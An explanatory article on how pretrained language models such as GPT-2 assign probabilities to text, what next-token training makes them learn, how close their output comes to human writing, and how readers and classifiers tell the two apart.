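# How pretrained language models imitate natural text, and why their output is hard to control

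## What a pretrained language model is and how it writes

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening of a document, it computes how likely each possible next word is. A program can produce a text of any length by picking a word according to those probabilities, adding it to the opening, and repeating the computation. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in their lay guide *Language Models*, describe the task as next-word prediction and note that the idea is decades old. They also distinguish the language model from the products that companies build on it, such as ChatGPT.

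Developers pretrain a modern language model by adjusting a large neural network to predict, word by word, an enormous collection of mostly human-written documents. The resulting model can write a plausible news story, recipe or forum argument. Which of these it writes, and whether the text is polite or accurate, depends a good deal on what was common in the collection, and users have no direct way to control it. To get the text they want, people write better openings for the model to continue, train the network further, or use steering, which pushes the output toward a chosen property during generation without changing the network. Each of these methods intervenes at some point in the fairly simple procedure that produces the text.

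### Tokens

The model reads and writes text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a single character. All the tokens it can use come from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A vocabulary of only whole words would lack any name or misspelling that its compilers had not foreseen. Single characters can spell anything, but using only them would make every text very long.

The main example from here on is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019. Its designers, Radford, Wu and colleagues, chose a compromise called byte pair encoding, which they describe in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. The method starts from the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text. It finds the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a sample of writing, adds the pair to the vocabulary as a new unit, and repeats. Frequent words end up as single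 tokens, while rare words stay in pieces. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries: the 256 bytes, 50,000 merged units and a marker for the end of a document.

Radford and colleagues found that byte-pair encoding wasted vocabulary entries on many versions of common words, such as "dog" followed by a full stop, an exclamation mark or a question mark. They therefore prevented merges between different kinds of character, with an exception for spaces, which is why a typical GPT-2 token is a word together with the space before it. Because text in any script can be represented as bytes, the model can assign a probability to any text.

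### The chain rule

Even short texts are too numerous for a table of probabilities. There are about 3 × 10²³ different sequences of just five GPT-2 tokens. The chain rule of probability gets round the difficulty by splitting the probability of a text x, made up of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, into a product with one factor per token:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

or, more briefly, p(x) = ∏ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to n. The upright bar means "given". Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The rule is an identity that holds for every distribution over sequences, so nothing is lost in the splitting, and whatever a model gets wrong about language sits in its estimates of the factors. Researchers call a model of this design autoregressive.

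The practical reason for the design, according to Radford and colleagues, is that it makes it feasible to compute p(x) and sample from it, and to do both for the continuation of a given opening. Such an opening is called a prefix, and a prompt is a prefix that someone writes to get a certain result. The factors directly give the probability of an ending given a beginning, but not the probability of a beginning given an ending, or of the next word given that the finished text should be, for example, cheerful.

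### From a prefix to a probability for every token

The network that supplies the factors in GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. It first turns each token of the prefix into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the smallest version and 1,600 in the largest), and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers.

In every layer, an operation called attention compares the vector at each position with the vectors at that position and earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and updates the vector with a weighted average of information from those positions. In the prefix "The dog that chased the cats", for example, a large weight on "dog" at the last position could carry forward the fact that the subject is singular, making "was" more probable than "were" as the next word. A small additional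 network then processes each vector separately before the next layer begins. No information passes from later tokens to earlier ones, so the same network can estimate every factor in the chain rule without access to the token it has to predict.

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then makes probabilities out of the scores. If z(v) is the score of token v, then

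p(v | prefix) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

where the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary. With only three tokens and the scores 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and division by their sum gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. An exponential is never zero. Softmax therefore leaves every token with some chance at every step, however small, and every possible text with some probability.

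The parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the network that determine how it compares, averages and transforms the vectors. Training sets them, and they stay constant while the model generates text.

### Sampling one sentence

The network outputs a list of probabilities, and a separate rule picks a token from it. The simplest rule, ancestral sampling, draws each token at random with exactly the probability the model gives it. Suppose a model starts from the marker between documents and gives the following invented probabilities.

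| Text so far | Some of the candidates for the next token | Token drawn |
|---|---|---|
| (start of document) | The 0.05, I 0.03, In 0.02 | The |
| The | first 0.02, dog 0.01, new 0.01 | dog |
| The dog | was 0.12, barked 0.06, slept 0.02 | slept |
| The dog slept | in 0.28, full stop 0.25, on 0.15 | full stop |
| The dog slept. | It 0.10, The 0.07, end of document 0.04 | end of document |

To make the third draw, the computer can lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1. The word "was" covers 0 to 0.12, "barked" covers 0.12 to 0.18, "slept" covers 0.18 to 0.20, and the other words in the vocabulary cover the rest. The computer picks a random point on the line, in this case 0.193, which selects "slept". It adds "slept" to the prefix, and the network computes a new list of probabilities.

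By the chain rule, the probability of the whole document is the product of the five drawn probabilities:

0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.0000001

That is one in ten million. Without the final factor, the product is 0.0000025, or one in 400,000, which is the probability that a document begins with this sentence, whatever comes after it. Probabilities this small are normal for reasonable sentences because there are so many of them.

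None of "dog", "slept", the full stop or the end of the document was the most likely continuation at its step. A program that always took the most likely token would have begun "The first" and would write the same text every time. The model's probabilities for whole texts make up the model distribution, p. Ancestral sampling draws from p exactly, so over a very large number of runs it would produce "The dog slept." about once in ten million. Other decoding rules, such as those that use temperature or truncation, change the probabilities before the draw and so sample from a different distribution.

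Researchers also treat the training documents as samples from a second distribution, the text distribution p*. Nobody can write p* down, because only the documents are available. Cross-entropy and perplexity, the standard measures of how well p fits the documents, are computed from the same factors multiplied in the example.

### GPT-2 and its training text

GPT-2 followed this scheme with few additions. OpenAI announced it in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) as a model "trained simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Radford and colleagues trained four versions, with 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters in 12, 24, 36 and 48 layers. OpenAI later corrected the three smaller counts to 124, 355 and 774 million, and both sets of labels are in use. Strictly, GPT-2 is the name of the largest version, though most people use it for all four.

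Each version of GPT-2 has a context of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words of English, which is twice the context of its predecessor, GPT. When a text is longer than this, the model computes the probability of each next token from only the most recent tokens that fit in the context.

Radford and colleagues considered using Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but found many of its documents unintelligible. Sorting the web by hand would have cost too much, so they relied on the votes of users on the discussion site Reddit. They built their training collection, WebText, from the pages behind outbound links that had earned at least 3 karma, the site's points for approval. This gave them 45 million links, none newer than December 2017. Removing duplicates and doing some cleaning left slightly over 8 million documents. They also removed all Wikipedia pages, because many test datasets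 draw on Wikipedia and an overlap would have made the results harder to interpret.

So the p* that GPT-2 approximates is the distribution of text on pages that Reddit users of that period linked to and liked, excluding Wikipedia. Radford and colleagues took three points of karma as a rough sign that readers had found a page interesting, educational or just funny. They did not select for accuracy or politeness, except to the extent that Reddit users rewarded those qualities.

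The samples that made GPT-2 famous also departed from plain ancestral sampling. OpenAI said it had chosen them by hand and used top-k truncation, which discards all but the k most probable tokens at each step. The company first published only the smallest version of the model because it was concerned about misuse. In May 2019 it added the 345-million-parameter version, a portion of WebText, and outputs from all four model sizes with and without truncation, about 250,000 samples for each setting. This release let outsiders compare the model's text with the text it imitates.

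### Base models and post-trained models

GPT-2 is a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. A base model continues documents. If its prefix is a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam paper, because both are natural continuations. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, give a recent example in *The Persona Selection Model*. The base model behind Anthropic's assistant Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he also wants. In the completion, David gives her a lukewarm reference.

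A pretrained language model can act as a crude assistant with no further training. The user's request goes into a prefix written as a dialogue between a person and an assistant, and the model's completion of the assistant's next turn serves as the reply. Marks and colleagues mention a 2021 version in which fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant came before the request. This works because the model is still predicting text, and the prefix makes helpful text the probable continuation.

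Developers now also change the model's parameters after pretraining, in a phase known as post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a typical sequence. Supervised finetuning trains the base model on examples of good responses. Preference tuning then trains it on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning rewards outputs that pass a check, such as correct answers to mathematics problems. A post-trained model still generates one token at a time, but its developers have deliberately moved its distribution away from that of the original documents.

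Almost everyone who uses a language model today uses one that was trained further after pretraining. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which the company released in July of that year, describes both stages. Anthropic pretrained the model on public information from the internet, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. It then used "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" to make the model an assistant with the values the company had set out for it. An experiment on such a model measures the combined effects of pretraining and later training, which are hard to tell apart.

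To study imitation by itself, a researcher needs a base model with public weights, and preferably its training text to compare the output with. The weights are much easier to get. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 base-model releases against 24 criteria for pretraining disclosure. The 27 releases that offered little beyond their weights met 5.2 criteria on average, and none disclosed enough for an outsider to rebuild the training data. The 14 fully open releases met 16.1 on average, and all of them disclosed enough to rebuild the data. Islam and Zaman acknowledge that part of this gap comes from how they grouped the releases, which was based partly on access to data and code.

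The label "base" has also become loose. Arcee AI says that most models released as base models already include instruction data or early stages of alignment. It gave the name *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* to a snapshot of its own model from before any such material was added, after 10 trillion tokens of pretraining, and published the weights in January 2026. The model has 398 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are used for any one token. But the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a training corpus that combines selected web text with synthetic data, so even this model does not imitate only human writing.

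Olmo 3 is probably the closest current counterpart to GPT-2. Its base models have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and have a context of about 65,000 tokens, compared with GPT-2's 1,024. The finished base models are not trained purely on natural text either, because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in a second stage of 100 billion tokens to prepare the models for post-training. But they released the data for every stage and all the intermediate versions of the models, so a researcher can use the version from the end of the first stage, which learned mainly from ordinary crawled documents. The newer *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a similar release, a model with 16 billion parameters and public versions from each major stage of training. Researchers can therefore run the same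 experiment on the model before and after its developers began to turn it into an assistant.

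## What next-token training makes a model learn

Before training, the network's parameters are random numbers, and the probabilities it computes for the next token are useless. Pretraining improves them by repeating one operation a very large number of times. The computer runs the network on passages from the training collection, checks what probability the network gave to each token that actually came next, and changes the parameters slightly in the direction that would have raised those probabilities. These changes lower the loss, which is the average of −ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the tokens. A token's term in this average is 0.69 if the network gave it a probability of 0.5, 4.61 if the probability was 0.01, and 0 if it was 1.

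The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so by the chain rule the losses on a document's tokens add up to −ln p(x), the negative log probability of the whole document. The unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for base 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

### Cross-entropy and the distance from real text

If the documents come from the text distribution p*, the average loss per document settles, as the number of documents grows, at the cross-entropy

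H(p*, p) = Σ p*(x) ln (1 / p(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible texts. Multiplying and dividing by p*(x) inside the logarithm splits this into two parts:

H(p*, p) = Σ p*(x) ln (1 / p*(x)) + Σ p*(x) ln (p*(x) / p(x)) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

The first part is the entropy of the text distribution, which is the loss of an ideal predictor that uses p* itself. It is above zero because human writers often could have continued in more than one way, and it does not depend on the model. The second part is the KL divergence, the extra loss from using p in place of p*.

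The divergence is never negative, because ln y is at most y − 1 for every positive number y. Setting y = p(x)/p*(x) and averaging over p* shows that −KL(p* ‖ p) is at most Σ p(x) − Σ p*(x), which is at most zero. The divergence is zero only when p(x) = p*(x) for every text x. When training lowers the cross-entropy, it lowers the divergence by the same amount, so p* is the only distribution with the lowest possible loss.

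A single prediction illustrates both parts. Suppose that after a certain prefix, human writers continue with "in" half of the time, "on" a quarter of the time and a full stop a quarter of the time, while a model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The cross-entropy is 1.21 nats, of which 1.04 is the entropy of the human distribution and 0.17 is the divergence. Further training could remove the divergence but not the entropy.

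In practice, training averages the loss over a finite collection of documents, and a network could lower that average by memorising them. Developers therefore set some documents aside and measure the loss on those. Radford and colleagues held out 5% of WebText, GPT-2's training collection. They reported that all four versions of the model underfitted WebText and that the held-out score was still improving with more training time.

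Most reports give the score as perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy per token. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) write it as p(w₁, …, w_N) to the power −1/N for a test text of N words in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*. A model would have a perplexity of 20 if, at every step, it spread its probability evenly over 20 candidates that included the right one.

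Perplexity is an average, so rare but important predictions hardly affect it. A model should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", but such cases make up a small share of any text. Hu and colleagues ran 34 sets of these grammatical tests on 20 combinations of model type and amount of training data, and found that perplexity was a poor guide to the results. One type of model, trained on sentences with their grammatical structure marked, had higher perplexity than a plain recurrent network at every training set size but did better on the tests. The models they trained were small and learned from at most 42 million tokens, so the finding is better evidence about perplexity as a measure than about current systems.

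### A missing style costs more than nonsense

KL divergence weights each text by its probability under p*. The loss is therefore high when the model gives real text too little probability, but it has no separate penalty for text that only the model would produce.

Suppose half of all real documents are news reports and half are forum posts. Model A imitates news reports perfectly and gives forum posts a probability of zero. Its loss on any forum post is −ln 0, which is infinite, so a single forum post makes its average loss infinite. Model B covers both styles in the right proportions, but it gives 10% of its probability to nonsense that nobody would write. It gives every real document 0.9 times the correct probability, so its divergence is −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats.

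Softmax never produces an exact zero, so model A would have to give forum posts some probability. But even if that probability were one in a million in total, model A's divergence would still be 6.2 nats, about sixty times that of model B.

Exchanging the two distributions reverses the ranking. KL(p ‖ p*) weights each text by how often the model produces it. For the original model A it is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because A writes only news reports, all of them good, and its only fault is that it writes twice as many as it should. For model B it is infinite, because p* gives B's nonsense zero probability. Someone who only reads the output might well prefer A. Training cannot directly minimise this reversed divergence, because that would require the value of p* for texts the model has written, which nobody knows.

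The 0.105 nats in the example apply to a whole document. Over 1,000 tokens, that is about 0.0001 nats per token, too little to notice in a training curve, although one sample in ten would be nonsense. If model B instead put 10% of its probability on bad tokens at every step, it would lose 0.105 nats per token, and only about one sample in 200 would contain no bad tokens in its first 50.

The loss therefore strongly pushes a model to assign probability to everything in the collection, including rare and unpleasant text, but only weakly pushes it to remove the little probability that remains on text outside the collection.

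### Small errors over long texts

The divergence between distributions over whole texts is the sum of the divergences at the individual steps:

KL(p* ‖ p) = Σₜ E [ KL( p*(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ‖ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ) ],

where E is the average over prefixes of real documents. Errors that look tiny at one step therefore grow with the length of the text. A gap of 0.05 nats per token raises perplexity by only about 5%, and a reader would have trouble seeing any difference between the two sets of predictions. Over 1,000 tokens it amounts to 50 nats. On a logarithmic average, the model then gives a real document of that length a probability that is too small by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹.

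The ratio p*(x)/p(x) also measures how strongly a text x suggests that a human wrote it rather than the model. With a gap of 0.05 nats per token, a 20-token human sentence provides 1 nat of evidence on average, or odds of less than 3 to 1. A thousand tokens are enough to identify the writer for anyone who could compute both probabilities. A model can therefore write convincing individual sentences and still be far from p* as a distribution over documents.

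The same total can come from different kinds of error. Fifty nats might come from slightly wrong frequencies for common words, which no reader would notice, or from a few very bad predictions where the text depends on something several pages back.

### Which text the model approaches

Developers fix the text distribution p* when they choose the training documents, since there is no single distribution of "English" that every choice samples from. GPT-2's developers selected web pages using Reddit votes. A different filter would have produced a different p*, and a model that matched the first p* perfectly would not match the second.

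Even ordinary phrases can differ in meaning between kinds of text. Serrano and colleagues point out that "runs for a long time" would be praise in a review of a battery-operated toothbrush, but is not obviously praise in a film review. A model trained on film reviews would learn the wrong associations for toothbrush reviews, even if its loss on film reviews were low.

Radford and colleagues measured how far GPT-2's training on WebText carried over to other collections by computing its perplexity on standard test sets without training on any of them. The largest version beat the best published result on seven of eight datasets. Four of the perplexities, where lower is better, show how uneven the gains were:

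| Test text | Previous best | Smallest GPT-2 | Largest GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 99.8 | 35.13 | 8.63 |
| Penn Treebank | 46.54 | 65.85 | 35.76 |
| WikiText-103 | 18.3 | 37.50 | 17.48 |
| One Billion Word | 21.8 | 75.20 | 42.16 |

LAMBADA measures how well a model predicts the last word of a passage. The passages were chosen so that people can guess this word only if they have read at least 50 tokens of context. GPT-2 had learned to use distant context because its training data, WebText, consists of whole pages, and a model can lower its loss on them by using what came much earlier.

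The One Billion Word set is the exception. Its sentences are shuffled, so the preceding text, which helps with prediction on an ordinary page, is useless or misleading. Radford and colleagues thought GPT-2 did poorly partly because of this shuffling and partly because One Billion Word is the largest of the datasets, which gave systems trained on it plenty of matching text to learn from. Formatting also hurt GPT-2's scores on some test sets, which detach punctuation from words or replace rare words with a placeholder that occurs only 26 times in WebText. When Radford and colleagues reversed as much of this processing as they could, GPT-2's perplexity improved by 2.5 to 5 points.

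A recent experiment isolates the effect of order. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, cut the text before a chosen point into chunks and shuffled all but the nearest. They measured how much this context helped current base models predict what came next. Each chunk stayed intact, but once the context was long enough to hold several chunks, it helped less than the original text did. The loss was smaller with chunks of 2,400 tokens than with chunks of 24.

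GPT-2's errors on LAMBADA show another difference between a model's training text and the question it is tested on. The largest version initially got 52.66% of the last words right. Radford and colleagues found that most of its errors were valid continuations of the sentence but not valid final words. After "She gave the letter to her", for example, "older" is a reasonable next word but cannot be the last one. The model estimates the probability of the next word given the words so far, while the test requires the probability given also that the sentence ends there. Filtering very common function words out of the candidates, a crude correction, raised the accuracy to 63.24%.

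### Inferring the kind of document

A collection such as WebText contains many kinds of document, and no label tells the network which kind it is reading. Good prediction still depends on it. If πₖ is the share of documents of type k and pₖ is the distribution of text within that type, the text distribution is a mixture:

p*(x) = Σₖ πₖ pₖ(x).

Dividing the probability of a prefix plus one more token by the probability of the prefix alone gives the correct next-token probability,

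p*(xₜ | prefix) = Σₖ P(k | prefix) · pₖ(xₜ | prefix),

with weights from Bayes' rule,

P(k | prefix) = πₖ pₖ(prefix) / Σⱼ πⱼ pⱼ(prefix).

Here pₖ(prefix) is the probability that a document of type k begins with the prefix. The best prediction is therefore an average of the predictions for each type, weighted by the type's probability given the text so far.

Suppose that 2% of documents are recipes, and that a document begins with "Preheat the" with probability 0.01 if it is a recipe and 0.00001 if it is not. The probability that a document is a recipe and begins this way is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. The probability that it is something else and begins this way is 0.98 × 0.00001 = 0.0000098. Seeing these two words therefore raises the probability that the document is a recipe from 2% to 0.0002 / 0.0002098, or about 95%.

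The new weights change the next prediction. Suppose "oven" follows "Preheat the" with probability 0.9 in recipes and 0.3 in other documents. The updated weights give "oven" a probability of 0.87, compared with 0.31 under the original weights of 2% for recipes and 98% for other documents. Whenever "oven" is the next word, the updated weights lower the loss by about 1 nat, and training changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. The same calculation applies to any hidden property that affects the wording, such as the topic, the date, the writer's opinion or whether the writer is a native speaker.

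This is also why the output looks realistic. In ancestral sampling, the model starts with no particular type of text. The first few tokens, drawn at random, make one type much more probable than the others, and later tokens come mostly from that type. A text that starts as a recipe goes on to list temperatures and quantities in the usual order, although the program contains no plan for a recipe.

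The formulas describe the probabilities a perfect model must output. Experiments have to establish whether a real network contains a distinct record of the document type, and whether changing that record would change the text it generates.

### Authors and their intentions

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, extends the argument from types of document to the people who write them. He claims that current models, while predicting the next word, sometimes form partial, approximate representations of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions. He also claims that these representations influence what the model generates, much as a person's intentions influence what they write. In one of his examples, a sampled text begins with a promise of the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Few documents in any collection express that view, but predicting the rest of the sentence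 well requires some idea of what else a person who held it would believe.

Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another set, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten propositions by a single author, who is not identified. He trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles. Of the new articles it generated, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the third. A linear classifier applied to the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy on new articles. When Andreas set the internal state to its average value for articles by the first kind of author, the network produced that author's propositions 89% of the time.

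The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, and so does the network from one sample to the next. Andreas therefore regards the network as a model of many agents rather than an agent with beliefs of its own. In his account, the context determines which agent the network imitates.

Evidence from real text comes from a 2017 experiment by Alec Radford and two co-authors, who trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in the network indicated whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a very high or very low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) used classifiers to extract facts about objects in a story from the internal states of two larger models, with up to 97% accuracy. When they edited the representation of a beaker to make the beaker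 empty, the models never generated an instruction to pour it out. Prompts that describe a particular kind of author also rely on the model's ability to infer such properties from text.

The evidence that models represent simple properties of text, such as sentiment, is stronger than the evidence that they represent writers' beliefs and intentions. Andreas says the experiments reveal only limited aspects of belief and intention that are useful for particular tasks. All the experiments are in English, and the models he discusses had trouble with negation and with keeping track of which object a phrase refers to. He also allows that syntax alone might still explain the predictions. But the interventions show that the network uses the information, since changing the sentiment unit changed the reviews. A classifier can't show this by itself, because it can find a pattern that has no influence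 on the network's output.

### Form and meaning

Andreas was responding in part to an argument that models trained in this way cannot learn meaning. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and the communicative intent behind it, which concerns something outside language, and understanding as recovering that intent from the expression. They use "language model" for any system trained only to predict strings. They argue that such a system cannot learn the relation between expressions and intents because its training data contain only the expressions.

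They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies very accurately, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a coconut catapult, the octopus can send the kind of encouragement B used to send, but it has never seen a coconut or a rope and could not build the device. When A is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar request, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

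Bender and Koller answer the objection that such models do well on tests that seem to require understanding. Where researchers looked closely, the models were often exploiting accidental patterns in the test. BERT, a 2018 Google model, scored well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but its score fell to chance when researchers added negated versions of the examples so that certain words no longer predicted the answer. Bender and Koller also say that readers supply much of the meaning themselves. A accepts the octopus's messages because people who write English sentences usually mean something by them.

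Andreas replies that the intents leave traces in the text. People write because they believe and want certain things, so their documents carry statistical information about those beliefs and desires. A model can recover some of this information for the same reason it can learn the difference between a recipe and a news report. Bender and Koller also write that whatever the octopus learned reflects the speakers' intents, but they hold that reproducing the distribution is not enough for meaningful communication.

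Much of the disagreement is about what counts as meaning. If meaning must include a link to actual coconuts, Andreas's experiments do not show it, since his network relates propositions only to other propositions. The loss cannot settle the question either. It depends only on the probabilities of strings, so two systems with the same probabilities have the same loss, whatever either of them understands. GPT-2's reply about the bear is weak evidence for a claim about what is possible in principle, because a better predictor of web pages would at least have learned the usual advice about bears. Good answers from today's assistants are not a clear counterexample either, since their post-training puts them outside Bender and Koller's definition of a language model.

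For predicting and controlling text, it is enough that a model trained only on strings can represent a property such as sentiment, and that changing the representation can change the output.

### The entropy that no model can remove

The remaining unknown in the decomposition is H(p*), the loss a model would still have if it matched the text distribution exactly. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated it for English in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), using experiments in which a person guessed a text letter by letter from an alphabet of 26 letters and the space. If all 27 symbols were equally likely and independent, each would carry 4.76 bits.

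In the version of the game that gave his estimate, the subject kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. These numbers contain the same information as the text. An identical twin who always made the same guesses could turn them back into the original. If qᵢ is the share of letters that an ideal guesser gets at the i-th guess, the entropy per letter lies between two bounds:

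Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ H ≤ − Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ.

Suppose the first guess is right 80% of the time and the second is right the other 20%. Two different guessers could produce this record. One faces the same 80-to-20 uncertainty at every letter, which gives the upper bound of 0.72 bits. The other is certain at 60% of the letters and has an even choice between two candidates at the other 40%, which gives the lower bound of 0.4 bits.

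Shannon took his samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When the subject knew the preceding 100 letters, 80 of 100 first guesses were correct, and the lower and upper bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. He summarised the result as roughly one bit per letter. He warned of considerable sampling error. The lower bound strictly holds only for an ideal guesser, though he expected it to hold for his subject too. He also thought that structure across paragraphs and chapters might lower the figure further, and that the figure would then depend more on the type of text.

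A language model's probabilities can replace the guesses in the same game. The model's average loss on real text is an upper bound on the entropy, because the divergence is never negative. GPT-2 reached 0.98 bits per character on text8, a sample of Wikipedia reduced to lower-case letters and spaces, which is within Shannon's range.

Studies of how loss falls with scale tried to estimate the floor by extrapolation. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) fitted power laws in model size, data and computation that had no floor, but noted that the loss had to level off eventually. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) added a constant for the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. This estimate depends on the formula chosen for the curve, the text collection and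 how the text is split into tokens, so it does not transfer directly to other text.

Recent measurements with much stronger models stay close to Shannon's figure for short texts. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to score 925 Reddit stories, none longer than about 2,500 tokens. The loss was 2.56 nats per token, which is between 0.9 and 1.2 bits per character if a token averages three to four characters, as they assume. They found lower entropy in children's stories than in general fiction and higher entropy in poetry, so even the loss that no model can remove depends on which documents are chosen.

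The bound keeps falling as contexts get longer. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how the loss of four models changed with the amount of preceding text. On a large collection of web pages, the loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters. Poems were harder to predict, and their loss seemed to level off. With more context, the models became almost certain of the next token in a growing share of cases, which the average loss does not show. Scheibner and colleagues also tracked one model during training and found that its predictions from short contexts were soon close to their final quality, while those from long contexts improved much more slowly.

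Lufkin and colleagues extended the measurements to documents of up to about 131,000 tokens, using four base models and two collections, one of historical books and one of scientific papers. They too found no plateau. Each doubling of the context lowered the loss further, by an amount that shrank as a power of the length. Their exponents imply that each doubling brings roughly 77 to 83% of the gain from the previous one. If that continued indefinitely, the gains would still add up to a finite amount, so a steady decline is compatible with a floor above zero. The decline does not show where the floor is, and Lufkin and colleagues treat it as unknown. Wolfgang Hilberg had earlier conjectured that the entropy per character falls to zero in the limit. Scheibner and colleagues consider their results consistent with this conjecture, although the decline they measured was much slower than projected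 from short texts.

One explanation for the slow decline is that hidden properties of the text are being inferred. Scheibner and colleagues describe a model in which every document has some underlying variable, such as its subject, that affects all its words. The estimate of that variable improves with every page. They calculate that this could explain the data without direct links between distant words only if less than half a bit of uncertainty per character remained once the variable was known. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) makes a related proposal, in which the hidden variable is the effective grammar of the text. Its formula fits the measured curves, but about equally well over a wide range of values for one of its constants, so the fit does not rule out other explanations.

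None of these measurements separates the entropy from the model's own error. Three of the four models that Scheibner and colleagues tested had nearly the same loss at long contexts, which suggests that their losses are approaching a property of the text, but models of similar design could also share a weakness. For most of the models, the loss also agreed closely with the uncertainty in their own predictions, but the researchers caution that this doesn't prove a good fit. By Shannon's figures, for example, a model that used only the frequency of each of the 27 symbols would have an uncertainty of 4.03 bits per symbol and the same loss on real English, about four times his estimate of the entropy.

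Memorised text would bias the result in the other direction, since a model's loss can be lower on a document from its training data than on new text of the same kind. Scheibner and colleagues included dated BBC news articles partly to test models on text published too late to be in the models' training data. A loss of 2.56 nats per token on a set of stories could therefore be almost all entropy, or it could include a divergence of several hundredths of a nat per token, which adds up to a large divergence over a whole document. To measure the divergence and find out what it consists of, researchers have to compare model-generated text with human-written text.

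## How closely generated text matches human text

Calling a model's output realistic can mean that a single sample reads as if a person wrote it, that the samples are new text and not copies of training documents, or that a large body of samples has the same statistics as human writing. None of these implies the others. A program that printed training documents at random would produce human text with the right statistics, but none of it would be new. The invented model that wrote only convincing news reports would fool anyone who read a single report, but its samples as a whole would have the wrong statistics, since even a thousand of them would not include a forum post.

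### What readers can detect

OpenAI worried about fake news, so it worked with Cornell University to collect early evidence on how people respond to GPT-2's text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes this research. On a credibility scale that went up to 10, the 355-million-parameter version averaged 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so the last doubling in size raised the score only slightly. In an earlier Cornell survey, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for New York Times articles. Credibility is only indirect evidence of imitation, because a reader can believe an article without having asked who or what wrote it.

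In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) tested whether people could tell generated passages from human ones. Half of the passages came from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and half from the same web collection as its training text, so raters could not identify the human passages by their source. Raters guessed after seeing 16 tokens, again after twice as many, and so on up to 192. Paid workers recruited online were right about 50% of the time even on the longest passages, and over 70% of their "definitely" votes were for a human writer. University students who had first gone through ten examples as a group were right more than 70% of the time, with 71% accuracy on passages from plain ancestral sampling.

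A classifier did better. Ippolito and colleagues trained BERT on such passages, and it was right about 79% of the time on ancestral samples of 192 tokens. This figure also reveals something about the two distributions. If half of the texts come from each, the best accuracy that any judge could reach is

½ + ½ TV(p*, p),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of texts. An accuracy of 0.79 therefore means a distance of at least 0.58. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence is at least 2 × 0.58², or 0.67 nats per passage. The true value could be far higher. The workers' 50%, by contrast, sets no limit at all, because readers who miss every clue score 50% however different the distributions are.

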